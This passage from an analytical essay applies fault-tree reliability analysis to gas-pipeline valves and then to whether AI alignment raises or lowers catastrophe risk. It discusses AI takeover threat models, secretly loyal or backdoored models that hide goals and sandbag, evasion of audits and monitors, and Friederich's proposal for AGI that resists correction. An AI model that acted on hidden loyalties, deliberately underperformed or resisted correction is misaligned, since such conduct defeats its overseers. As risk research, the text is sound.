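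The advice may not hold if that improvement is not feasible. In the second row of the first table, with qI at 0.01 and qR at 0.05, an isolation valve that always stuck open would reduce the risk from 0.0024 to 0.0005. To get the same result with the isolation valve in service, the engineer would have to reduce qR from 0.05 to 0.01. If nobody could build such a relief valve, removing the isolation valve would prevent more explosions than keeping it. The best reason to keep it would then be something outside the top event, such as the harm done by gas that escapes without igniting.

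Beeson and Andrews make a similar recommendation for their leak-protection system, a more detailed version of the pipeline. Gas can leak from the pipe or a flange, and the isolation valve has a controller that can also fail, which gives eight prime implicants. They extend four more importance measures to non-coherent systems and apply them to this example. One of these, the Fussell–Vesely measure, ranks component states by how likely they are to contribute to system failure. The failed relief valve ranks first, followed by the working states of the isolation valve and its controller. Beeson and Andrews conclude that engineers who want to improve the safety equipment should start with the relief valve.

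They add that efforts to improve the isolation unit should focus on the controller, because it is less reliable than the valve. In their tree, however, the slope of the risk with respect to the controller's failure probability is the probability of a leak, times the probability that the isolation valve works, times qI − qR. A better controller therefore reduces the risk only if ignition is more likely than a failed relief valve (qI > qR). The controller's lower reliability leaves more room for improvement, but improving it could still increase the risk.

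### Changing more than one probability

The slope gives the effect of changing one component alone. Suppose, in the second row of the first table, the plant can replace the isolation valve with a perfect one, improve the relief valve so that it fails 0.5% of the time instead of 5%, or do both.

| Change | Probability of an explosion |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0024 |
| Perfect isolation valve only | 0.0025 |
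| Better relief valve only | 0.0002625 |
| Both | 0.00025 |

The perfect isolation valve raises the risk if the plant installs it alone, but lowers it slightly once the relief valve is better. Borgonovo shows how to divide the total change in risk exactly into the effect of each component alone and the effects of their interaction. Here the isolation valve alone adds 0.0001, the relief valve alone subtracts 0.0021375, and the interaction subtracts another 0.0001125, for a total reduction of 0.00215.

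Borgonovo's total-order importance measures a component's own effect plus every interaction it takes part in, as a share of the total change. The relief valve's share is about 104.7% and the isolation valve's is about 0.6%. They add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction. The isolation valve's share is positive, so it contributes slightly to the reduction once the interaction is counted, although its initial slope pointed the other way. Beeson and Andrews warn against repeatedly upgrading whichever component currently ranks worst and then recalculating, because the design can end up alternating. They recommend considering the measures as a whole.

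The sign of the effect can also change over time. Suppose the relief valve fails unnoticed at a rate of 5% a year, a yearly inspection restores it to perfect condition, and qI stays at 0.01. For the first ten weeks or so after each inspection, the relief valve is less likely to have failed than gas is to ignite, so a better isolation valve reduces the risk, but it increases the risk for the rest of the year. Because qR averages about 2.5% over the year, the better isolation valve increases the risk overall. Inspecting the relief valve every four months would bring the average below 1%, and the better isolation valve would then reduce the risk overall.

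Borgonovo's slides discuss a related property called "time consistency". A system is time-consistent if, at every time, assuming a component has failed never makes the system less likely to fail. If a system lacks this property, there are times after which it is better off without repairs.

Finally, all these calculations assume that components fail independently. Miziuła and Navarro point out that this is often unrealistic, as with the wheels of a car or the engines of a plane, and that when failures are dependent, the different ways of calculating Birnbaum's measure give different results. They study coherent systems, but in a non-coherent system those results can even have opposite signs.

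Suppose both of the pipeline's valves fail when, and only when, their shared compressed-air supply is out, which is 5% of the time. The relief valve then fails only when the isolation valve sticks open, so the pipe never bursts from trapped pressure. With qL at 0.05 and qI at 0.01, the probability of an explosion is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000025. Making the isolation valve more reliable would raise this risk, even though plant records would seem to support the change by showing explosions only when that valve had stuck. If the engineer gives the isolation valve its own backup supply and leaves the relief valve as it is, the isolation valve closes after every leak while the relief valve still fails 5% of the time. The probability of an explosion rises to 0.0025, a hundred times what it was.

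## The case that success at alignment opens a path to catastrophe

Some philosophers argue that successful alignment, like closing the pipeline's isolation valve, prevents one kind of catastrophe but makes another possible. An AI that does what people want will not disempower humanity in pursuit of other goals, but the people it obeys may use it to disempower everyone else.

### The argument as a fault tree

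The argument takes for granted that someone builds AI powerful enough to overpower humanity, just as the analysis of the gas-detection system took the leak for granted. The basic events are then:

- A: alignment fails.
- T: a misaligned AI would disempower humanity, because neither its goals nor outside safeguards prevent it.
- U: people would cause a catastrophe with an aligned AI, because neither their motives nor outside safeguards prevent it.

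The top event is a catastrophe of either kind:

catastrophe = (A AND T) OR (NOT A AND U).

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) gives a detailed version of the argument but does not include a fault tree. The expression is an interpretation of the paper's reasoning, simplified by treating alignment as all or nothing.

This failure structure has the same form as the crossroads and the pipeline after a leak, so its three prime implicants are {A, T}, {NOT A, U} and the hidden one, {T, U}. The hidden one means that if a misaligned AI would take over and people would misuse an aligned one, a catastrophe happens whether or not alignment succeeds.

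| Situation | Alignment fails | Alignment succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither T nor U | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| T only | Takeover catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| U only | No catastrophe | Misuse catastrophe |
| Both T and U | Takeover catastrophe | Misuse catastrophe |

Successful alignment makes the outcome worse only when U holds and T does not. If every misaligned AI would take over, T would always be true and the expression would simplify to A OR U, which is coherent. Aligned AI could still lead to a misuse catastrophe, but better alignment could never raise the total risk. Anyone who believes that it can must therefore show that a misaligned AI might leave humanity in charge and that, in the same circumstances, people would misuse an aligned one.

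### Power for whoever gives the orders

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung build on Friederich's 2023 argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive abilities. By definition, a completely aligned AGI tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is. A person or group with a near-monopoly on such a system might have far more power than any present technology gives, including nuclear weapons.

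Friederich describes three ways this could end badly. Operators could use the AGI as a weapon. A dictator could use it to remove every internal and external threat to the regime. Or a ruler could hand over more and more authority to the AGI until nobody could take it back. Friederich considers no single scenario especially likely, but expects some catastrophic misuse in time, because power corrupts and even well-meaning operators eventually have successors.

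Misalignment is mainly a danger of the transition to AGI and largely disappears if engineers learn to align these systems and do so, but the risk of misuse lasts as long as aligned AGI exists. Even a 0.5% chance of a misuse catastrophe each year would mean a roughly 39% chance of at least one over a century if the annual risk never fell.

Friederich doubts that regulating who may use AGI, and for what, would be a sufficient remedy, and compares an AGI aligned with a political leader to an army that puts the leader's wishes above the rules. If the leader broke the rules, the AGI would not resist, and other people might be too weak to enforce them.

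Friederich proposes instead that liberal democracies develop AGI that is unaligned but "symbiotic" with humans. It would support human welfare and respect people's rights, but it would not try to do what any particular person wanted, and it would resist anyone who tried to take control of it. One model for this AGI is academia, whose norms help protect research from powerful patrons, and another is a constitutional court.

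In reliability terms, this is a forced failure like those that Johnston and Matthews recommend. The designers disable obedience and aim for a state in which A is true but T is not. An engineer can test an ordinary switch before relying on it, but symbiotic AGI would have to resist people who wanted to redirect it. If its designers gave it the wrong goals, they might be unable to correct those goals. Friederich accepts that nobody can predict what other preferences such systems would develop.

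The proposal still requires solving the technical problem of alignment, because the designers would have to give an AI the goals they intended. Friederich grants that some people would call the result alignment in a broader sense. The proposal's objection is to making an AI obey particular operators.

### Would a misaligned AI take over?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the choice between the two dangers the "AGI alignment dilemma". To argue for the danger of takeover, they rely on the instrumental convergence thesis, which Omohundro and Bostrom made influential. According to this thesis, power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so an AI with almost any goal has a reason to seek them. If it could easily disempower humanity, doing so would let it pursue its goal without interference.

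Sharadin argues that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than moderate power does, and that trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks as well as benefits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior AGI, and that extreme power would help with open-ended goals such as "maximize pleasure", which have no limits in time or space, unlike "have fun tonight". They add that even if an AGI had a better way to reach its goal, it might seek power as well.

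The other objection is that an AGI may have no consistent final goal. Its training might instead produce many competing rules of thumb that apply only in certain situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that an AGI would almost certainly be able to plan, and that a planner would recognize the value of power. Training also selects rules of thumb because they work, so some of them might involve seeking power.

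They conclude that the danger is credible but unproven. An AI with limited goals, or one that relies on rules of thumb instead of planning, might be misaligned and still be less likely to take over. They call this a "silver lining". The fault tree also needs this situation, in which U holds and T does not, to be non-coherent. A more convincing argument that misaligned AI would take over weakens the argument that better alignment could raise the total risk.

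### Whom the AI is aligned with

The risk of misuse depends mainly on whom the AI is aligned with, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the alignment target. The target could be the designers, the users, all of humanity or some other group. If an AGI gives no weight to the wishes of people outside the target, members of the target can use it against them without limit. Anyone who believes that a misaligned AGI could overpower humanity should also believe that people in control of an aligned one could.

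But this argument fails if the target is broad enough to include every being whose interests matter morally. Then nobody is left outside, and the definition of alignment no longer implies a risk of misuse. In the fault tree, U would be impossible, and the expression would reduce to A AND T, which is coherent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore reject Friederich's purely conceptual argument and hold that whether alignment work raises the risk of misuse is a "contingent empirical question".

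They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. An AI is statically aligned if its goals match those of its target now, and dynamically aligned if its goals continue to match when the target's goals change. Dynamic alignment allows more kinds of misuse, because someone who wants to seize power in many steps, and to change plans along the way, needs an AI whose goals change with theirs. Static alignment allows fewer, but it can turn into misalignment if the target's goals change, which brings back the risk of takeover.

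An AI can also be only partially aligned with human goals. In the best case, an AGI is aligned enough not to take over but not enough for anyone to misuse it catastrophically. In the worst case, it is obedient enough to carry out one disastrous order but still likely to take over later. The fault tree cannot represent either case properly, because it has only two states for alignment.

### What alignment techniques do in practice

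Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then ask whether the techniques developers actually use make misuse easier. They stress that a technique can fail to prevent misuse without making it more likely. To show that alignment techniques increase the risk, they have to compare what people could do with aligned AI to what they could do without those techniques.

They consider two families of techniques. The first is learning from feedback. In its best-known form, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model provides the feedback instead of people. Developers usually want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, so they also train it to refuse dangerous requests.

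The other family, representation engineering, works on the model's internal activity. Researchers train a separate program to recognize how the model represents something such as honesty, then strengthen or insert that representation to change the model's behavior. The same technique can make the model more or less honest.

Constitutional AI and representation engineering both give people finer control over an AI, but neither restricts who has that control or what they use it for. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, the researchers who introduced constitutional AI acknowledged in 2022 that it also makes harmful systems easier to train. How far a technique increases the risk depends on who can use it. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internals, which normally only its developers have, unless they publish the model or someone steals it.

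Training for harmlessness reduces the risk that users will misuse a model, but people have repeatedly found ways around the safeguards. When a malicious user succeeds, the model's helpfulness and honesty make it more useful to them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model not trained to be helpful and honest would be much less dangerous, even without training to refuse harmful requests. Their comparison depends on this claim, which they support with reasoning rather than measurements.

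Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call misuse by designers the most straightforward scenario, because designers can use alignment techniques to give a model whatever goals they like. They note that companies did not train their models to obey them unconditionally, and that GPT-4 refused harmful requests even from its own developers. But this protection depends on the designers' goodwill or on strict control over them, and a malevolent government could be the one controlling them.

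Aligning an AGI with everyone's interests would not remove the risk, because someone with enough access could then use the same techniques to realign it with a much smaller group. Even the people it was originally aligned with would be at risk.

An AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse might use its superior abilities to prevent people from changing that goal. However, few customers want an assistant that resists their instructions. Many safety researchers also want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals after deployment. Corrigibility makes takeover less likely because people can fix a mistake, but it also lets a new controller redirect the system, which makes misuse more likely.

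Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see more promise in robustness research, which aims to keep an AI's behavior stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs. Robustness makes an AI harder to redirect without giving anyone a new way to steer it. But it also makes an AI more dangerous if its goals were bad from the start, because nobody can redirect it.

They conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably raise the chance of a misuse catastrophe, to the extent that they work as intended. They call the matter "necessarily speculative" and do not recommend giving up on alignment, which may be worth pursuing even if it always makes misuse more likely.

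Yum went further in 2024, arguing that progress on alignment is likely to make the world less safe overall. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, objects that Yum's table of good and bad outcomes includes cyberattacks, surveillance and bioweapons but not a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In fault-tree terms, Yum counts the harm on the NOT A branch but omits the worst harm on the A branch, so the table gives no reason to think that alignment raises the total risk.

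### Seizing power without human help

Of the forms of misuse, a seizure of power by a few people depends most clearly on obedient AI. Such a seizure normally needs many others to cooperate, but soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay, and workers can strike. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups, partly because they expect other soldiers to stay loyal to democratic institutions.

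Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how AI that surpasses human experts could remove this obstacle. It identifies three risk factors.

The first is AI openly loyal to a leader. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar point about AI aligned with a dictator's commands that performs the key functions of the state. Nobody needs to plan a coup in advance. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military hurries to deploy robots during a crisis. The developers have trained the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots would obey an illegal order.

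The second risk factor is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could use the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to one person. Each generation could pass this loyalty on to the next, until the military deployed systems that would take part in a coup. Researchers have built models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but only as demonstrations.

The third is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design. A small group could use it to plan a seizure of power, take control of other people's military systems or build its own force. Unlike the two kinds of loyalty, exclusive access can be dangerous even if governments and militaries have not deployed AI widely. A small force may be enough, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep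 other forces from intervening.

| Risk factor | People whose cooperation the leader no longer needs | Alignment that the plan requires |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Soldiers, officials and workers | With the leader |
| Secret loyalty | Fellow conspirators | With the hidden leader, but not with the official users |
| Exclusive access | Strategists, engineers and other experts | Enough to do the leader's tasks reliably |

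The risk factors can reinforce one another. Openly loyal AI inside a company could create secretly loyal AI for use elsewhere. Secretly loyal AI could also give the leader it serves exclusive access to its best abilities by deliberately performing worse for everyone else.

Secret loyalty shows why "alignment" means little without saying whom the AI is aligned with. Robots secretly loyal to a conspirator are aligned with the conspirator but not with the government that bought them. If A meant "AI is not aligned with the public", a coup with loyal robots would belong on the A branch, and the tree could lose its non-coherent structure. For the argument to work, A has to mean that the AI does not do what the people who actually control it want.

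Forethought states that AI makes coups more likely whether or not alignment succeeds. A leader might attempt a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal, and if the coup succeeded, the AI might then seize power for itself. All three risk factors therefore require either real alignment or a convincing imitation of it. In the fault tree, this AI takeover belongs to {A, T}, although it begins with a human decision to attempt a coup.

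Few leaders would stake a coup on obviously misaligned AI, because they would not trust it. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, likewise says that people may be less willing to use AI to seize power if they fear that it could turn on them. Failed alignment can therefore prevent a coup, but only if potential plotters know about it. Relying on this would mean relying on a breakdown, which the "no miracles" rule in engineering forbids.

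### Concentrated power without a coup

Power could also become concentrated through gradual changes, which Hadshar drew attention to in an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025. 80,000 Hours describes two such changes. If AI does most of the work, a government may come to depend on a few AI companies for its revenue and lose its economic reasons to serve its citizens. People who rely on AI for advice may also fail to notice what is happening if the AI subtly favors the companies that built it.

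The economic route requires only AI that is reliable enough to replace workers, not AI that is loyal to one person. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that if growth keeps accelerating, a small economic lead becomes proportionally larger, even if every country or company follows the same growth path. The advice route can occur without intent, because a company may accidentally introduce the bias through careless training. In that case, a failure of alignment helps concentrate power, so gradual concentration does not belong entirely on the NOT A branch.

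Obedient AI could also make concentrated power last. Past tyrannies depended on people who grew tired, disagreed or died. Strikes have no force when AI does the work, and a government run by AI could continue to pursue a dictator's aims after the dictator's death.

Progress on alignment could also bring powerful AI sooner, an effect the fault tree omits, because controllable AI is easier to sell and so could attract more investment. But if companies would build powerful AI anyway, keeping alignment techniques secret to slow this down might only make that AI less controllable.

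Some of the misuse that worries these writers does not require AGI. *Position* (2026), a paper addressed to alignment researchers, warns that governments and companies can use alignment methods for censorship, because methods that stop a model from giving dangerous answers can also stop it from giving politically unwelcome ones. Censorship is far from a global catastrophe, but it shows that the choice of alignment target already matters. Like Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, the paper does not call for an end to alignment research.

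*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that AI can cause harm while doing what its operators intend, but cautions that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe must also explain how that power becomes harmful and why courts, elections, rival states and other checks fail to correct it. U in the fault tree therefore stands for a chain of failures. A working alignment technique is only one of the conditions for a misuse catastrophe.

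## The case that alignment lowers risk overall

Better alignment could reduce the total risk even if obedient AI made some seizures of power easier. Whether it does depends on how much other harm would result if alignment failed, and on whether people can prevent misuse without making AI less aligned.

### Alignment as a precondition

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes the broad task of making the effects of AI good, or at least not catastrophic, from the narrower task of making AI systems behave as their designers intend. Success at the narrower task does not guarantee success at the broad one, because designers can have bad intentions. But Carlsmith considers failure at the narrower task a substantial barrier to good outcomes from AI in general.

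One reason is that most protections against misuse need AI that people can control. A developer may train a model to refuse illegal orders, a government may use AI to guard its networks, and a court may order a company to shut a system down. A capable system with other goals might pretend to have learned to refuse, let intruders into the networks or resist the shutdown. Carlsmith expects people to rely partly on well-behaved AI to detect and contain systems that seek power. If nearly all of the most capable systems were seeking power, few would be left to do this work.

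If alignment is strictly a precondition for safety, a powerful misaligned AI always causes a catastrophe. T, the event that a misaligned AI would disempower humanity, is then certain, and the fault tree for AI risk is coherent. Carlsmith does not claim that catastrophe is certain. Misaligned systems might interfere with one another, people would oppose them, and early accidents might lead to bans.

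A weaker claim is enough, however. The defender just has to show that U, the event that people would cause a catastrophe with an aligned AI, rarely holds without T. T and U both require outside safeguards to fail, which makes it likely that they occur together. Let S mean that the safeguards fail, M that a misaligned AI would try to take control, and H that the people in charge of an aligned AI would try to. Then T is M AND S, and U is H AND S. With A for failed alignment, as before,

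catastrophe = S AND ((A AND M) OR (NOT A AND H)).

A society that cannot stop a few people with obedient AI probably could not stop the same AI acting on its own. If so, alignment makes things worse only when the safeguards fail, the people controlling the AI want to seize power, and a misaligned AI would not have tried to seize it.

How rare that is depends on M. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues, like Sharadin, that we can't tell how much power an AI would seek just from the fact that power is useful. A parent needs some power to look after children, but doesn't need ever more of it. Svarc is defending the hope that future AI will have goals compatible with human survival. But if the argument is correct, a misaligned AI is also more likely to leave humanity in charge, which weakens the claim that alignment is a precondition.

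The two dangers may also need different safeguards, because a rogue AI would have to break into an army's systems, whereas a head of state already commands them.

### Risk models in which alignment only protects

Several well-known models of AI catastrophe treat failed alignment only as a cause of harm. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for the case in which an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and then seizes control. Its top layers are:

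```
Superintelligence causes a catastrophe  (top event)
└── AND
    ├── It gains a decisive advantage over humanity
    │   └── AND
    │       ├── Superintelligence of this kind is possible
    │       ├── People build an AI that can improve itself
    │       └── Containment fails
    └── It acts unsafely
        └── AND
            ├── Human attempts to make its goals safe fail
            ├── It does not make its own goals safe
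            └── Nothing deters it
```

The top event requires all six conditions at the bottom, so making the AI's goals safe always prevents it. Two of the conditions contain a negative, but each describes a missing protection, which is a kind of failure. Barrett and Baum are unsure whether safety measures built in before launch are enough, or whether measures taken while the AI improves itself are also needed. They mark this gate in the lower layers "AND/OR?", and the tree is coherent either way.

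Barrett and Baum's method allowed a different result, because they list NOT among the gates that a fault tree can use. The second path is missing because of the top event they chose and how they define safety. They call an AI's goals safe if those goals keep it from using its advantage to cause a major global catastrophe. An AI that caused one by obeying a tyrant would not meet this definition. They also count sabotage by a rogue member of the development team as a failure of goal safety, so their tree treats some misuse as a failure.

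Carlsmith's argument is a chain of six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. People become able to build, at reasonable cost, AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power.
2. They have strong incentives to build it.
3. Building a version that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that would, but that still looks attractive to use.
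4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith assigns a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them. If alignment research halved the probability of the third premise and left the others unchanged, the product would also halve. No improvement in alignment could raise the product. But Carlsmith explicitly leaves out scenarios in which AI gives power to human actors "in the wrong ways".

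Svarc's paper is a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, who describe four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If powerful AI is built anyway, its goals could keep it from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, which is again an AND gate. The catastrophe here is broader because it includes people losing the ability to make meaningful choices and control their own destiny, so a permanent tyranny might qualify. But alignment succeeds in this scheme only if the AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity. If an AI's goal were to serve a tyrant who wanted such an outcome, alignment would have failed by definition.

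These models are all consistent with people misusing an obedient AI. Barrett and Baum, and separately Carlsmith, set out to explain AI takeover, a different catastrophe, while Cappelen and colleagues define alignment so that it cannot contribute to a catastrophe. Given their premises, the models are therefore good evidence that better alignment reduces the risk of takeover, but they are not evidence about its effect on total risk.

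Analysts still tend to model each danger separately. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. It describes fault trees in terms of AND gates, OR gates and minimal cut sets, and concentrates on misuse in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction and on some forms of loss of control. An analyst with one tree for misuse and another for loss of control could easily miss that alignment appears in both, as a working component in the misuse tree and a failed one in the loss-of-control tree. The review also covers a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that comes closer to catching this, because analysts using it examine how an AI's competence and its incompetence each create hazards.

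### Is a secretly loyal AI aligned?

As with the secretly loyal robots, the answer depends on whose wishes count. Carlsmith defines an AI as misaligned if problems with its objectives make it do things its designers did not intend. If a company head builds an AI to carry out a hidden plan, and it does, it is aligned with that designer. In Carlsmith's extreme example, an agent that wants only to make paper clips builds another that wants the same, and the new agent is fully aligned with its builder. Barrett and Baum would presumably count the company head's tampering as a failure of goal safety.

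The effect of alignment research on the risk of a coup depends on what the research does for the conspirator. Better methods of instilling goals help a conspirator who needs an AI to stay loyal through later training and wait for the right moment, while better methods of finding hidden goals hinder them. The fault tree hides this difference because it combines both kinds of alignment research in the single event A. Anyone who wants alignment work to reduce the total risk therefore has a reason to favor research on inspecting AI over research on steering it.

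### Countermeasures to AI-enabled coups

Forethought's study of coups identifies open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access as the main risk factors. The countermeasures it recommends include rules for the use of AI, technical means of enforcing those rules, and ways to give more people the power to intervene.

Alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives, are the best example of a measure against both takeover and misuse. Marks and colleagues developed a method in 2025 to find objectives that emerged by accident, and Forethought argues that it applies even more directly to loyalties that someone planted. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the teams with access to the model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Forethought therefore wants auditors to see the model's internals and training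 data, and ideally the code behind them and a history of changes to that code.

Information security should make secret loyalties harder to plant. Forethought stresses that it has to withstand senior executives, who can demand access that other employees would not get. Companies could divide the work so that one team writes the rules for a model, another turns them into training data and a third trains the model. Several people could review all the code. A company could record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, store copies in several safe places and check regularly that nobody has altered the model.

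Other measures limit what a coup plotter could do with AI that works perfectly. Military orders could pass through several officials, so that no one person directs enough robots to stage a coup. Armed forces could buy AI from several independent suppliers. An AI could alert outsiders if someone asked it for help with a coup.

The table below shows how some of these measures might affect each danger. Forethought recommends them as protection against coups, so most of the last column is inference.

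| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden objectives | Can reveal a loyalty that someone planted | Can reveal a goal that arose by accident |
| Strong information security | Keeps insiders from altering a model or using one without safeguards | Makes it harder for an AI to copy itself elsewhere |
| Logging and review of AI use | Can reveal a plot spread over many sessions | Can reveal sabotage by the AI |
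| Several suppliers of military AI | Keeps one planted loyalty from reaching every system | Makes it less likely that one flaw affects every system |
| Sharing advanced AI with more people | Prevents exclusive access | May put dangerous systems in careless hands |
| Avoiding a single national AI project | Lets rival developers check one another | May speed up the race and leave less money for safety |

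The first four reduce both risks. All three prime implicants of the expanded fault tree, {S, A, M}, {S, NOT A, H} and {S, M, H}, include failed safeguards (S), so better safeguards help whether or not alignment succeeds, much as preventing leaks made the pipeline safer whatever the isolation valve did. They also avoid the drawback of Friederich's proposal to build AI that obeys nobody in particular, because legitimate users keep control.

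The last two rows involve a real conflict. Forethought acknowledges that a single project could reduce competitive pressure and better protect models from foreign spies, and concludes only that the danger of a coup counts against having one. It also grants that some abilities, such as weapons design, are too dangerous to release publicly, and suggests sharing those with a limited number of auditors and officials.

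### Safeguards that fail together

A long list of safeguards can give a false sense of security. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if every technique fails in exactly the same circumstances, in which case using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

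They examined seven alignment techniques for seven general causes of failure, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these causes. One such cause is that developers are unwilling to accept the drawbacks of safety measures, such as lower performance. This could also affect Forethought's countermeasures. Many of them slow down research, so a company in a race might abandon several at once.

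AI itself can be a shared cause. Suppose an automated auditor, a code reviewer and a network monitor would each miss a plot 10% of the time, independently of one another. All three would then miss it 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that all three run on the same model, and that there is a 5% chance that this model is working against its users. The probability that all three fail becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

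about 51 times as high. It makes no difference to this result whether a conspirator corrupted the model or its training went wrong. This may be the best form of the argument that alignment is a precondition. Alignment need not be the only protection for its failure to be disastrous, as long as the other protections depend on it.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances to one that fails less often. For example, suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a second safeguard that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first one does, would leave a 5% chance that both fail. Adding an independent safeguard that fails 30% of the time would leave a 3% chance.

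### Training models to refuse

Developers can also train a model to refuse to take part in a coup. This restricts the alignment target, so the model follows its users' wishes only within limits. Forethought observed in April 2025 that existing rules for AI behavior did not address coups, because AI was still too weak to help much with one. It recommended adding rules about coups to "model specs", OpenAI's name for documents that describe how a model should behave.

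Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) is a document of this type for the company's Claude models. It now includes a rule that Claude should "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the request, and compares this to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay published by the California Law Review, quotes the passage. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the document also requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity, and that earlier versions were softer guidelines.

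The constitution lists a global takeover, whether by AI or by a group of people (including Anthropic employees), among the most catastrophic outcomes. Both branches of the fault tree are therefore failures by Anthropic's standard. A Claude model that helped with a coup would count as misaligned, so training that worked perfectly would not produce such a model.

Training does not work perfectly. In the current online version of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may not always match the document and promises to be open about the differences, for example in its system cards. Anthropic also says that the constitution covers its main, generally available models, and that some models for specialized uses do not fully fit it. This exception could matter because two of Forethought's three risk factors involve AI that works inside governments and armed forces.

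Testing whether a model would refuse to help with a coup is also difficult. Forethought points out that some steps toward a coup, such as lobbying, are legal, and that looking for weaknesses in software is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. A plotter could also divide the work among many sessions that each look harmless. Forethought recommends that several independent groups try to get models to help with a coup, and that companies review usage records over time. For military AI, though, a review after the event may come too late, because obeying a single order could be enough for a coup to succeed.

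A model might also refuse everyone except the person who planted an exception. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove a "backdoor", a trained tendency to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the input. A model with a backdoor could pass ordinary refusal tests, so Forethought also wants audits.

### Rules written by people who could seize power

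The developers who write these rules are among the people best placed to carry out a coup. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published a version of this objection. A real constitution limits the ruler's power to protect the ruled, and Anthropic's document does not set out to do that.

Anthropic can also change the text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, argues that it is much too early to make changes difficult, because the document is at best a second draft on extremely hard questions. That is sensible, but making rules easy to correct also makes them easy to remove. A plotter inside the company might not need to change the text at all. Forethought notes that technical staff often train models further for their research, and that any such training could produce a model that breaks the original rules.

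Refusal training therefore protects well against ordinary users, but much less well against the head of the company. Forethought proposes putting the safeguards beyond any one person's control. Independent auditors should check models for hidden loyalties. If a company will not give outsiders full access, its own staff could do the deeper checks while outsiders do more limited ones. Companies should also have strong, independent boards and keep employees involved in decisions even after AI could replace them.

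Contracts could divide authority between companies and governments. A government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own, so those terms could forbid it from using AI for a coup. Each side could also have the right to veto especially dangerous projects. Laws would be harder to establish than company policies but also harder to remove.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that doing so would often harm other powerful people, who could resist. Many potential plotters may also consider a coup only if they happen to get an easy chance of success. And nobody yet knows who will be able to seize power, so even powerful leaders have a reason to support limits now.

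These replies are plausible but uncertain. The last one is much less convincing once a leader can see who is ahead. Dividing authority helps only if the people who share it are independent, and two code reviewers who owe their jobs to the same executive may not be. Forethought itself warns that two people could conspire to approve code that plants a loyalty.

If the company's AI is far better than anything outside auditors have, they might also fail to understand the newest ways to hide a loyalty. If they borrowed the company's AI to look for one, that AI might be disloyal too. Forethought therefore recommends giving auditors access to AI that is highly capable at AI research, and keeping several developers at a similar level so that their systems can monitor one another. The auditors would still need AI that does what they ask, so this protection against misuse would depend on successful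 alignment.

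## Safety measures that raise risk by changing what people do

The dispute so far has been about what alignment does when everything else stays the same. A third position is that a better safeguard can raise the risk because people who feel safer may go faster or further. People who hold this position can still accept that AI risk has a coherent failure structure, in which no safeguard causes harm by working.

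### A better alarm and a less careful operator

Suppose a tank overflows only if its high-level alarm fails (A) and the operator misses the rising level on the gauge (B):

overflow = A AND B.

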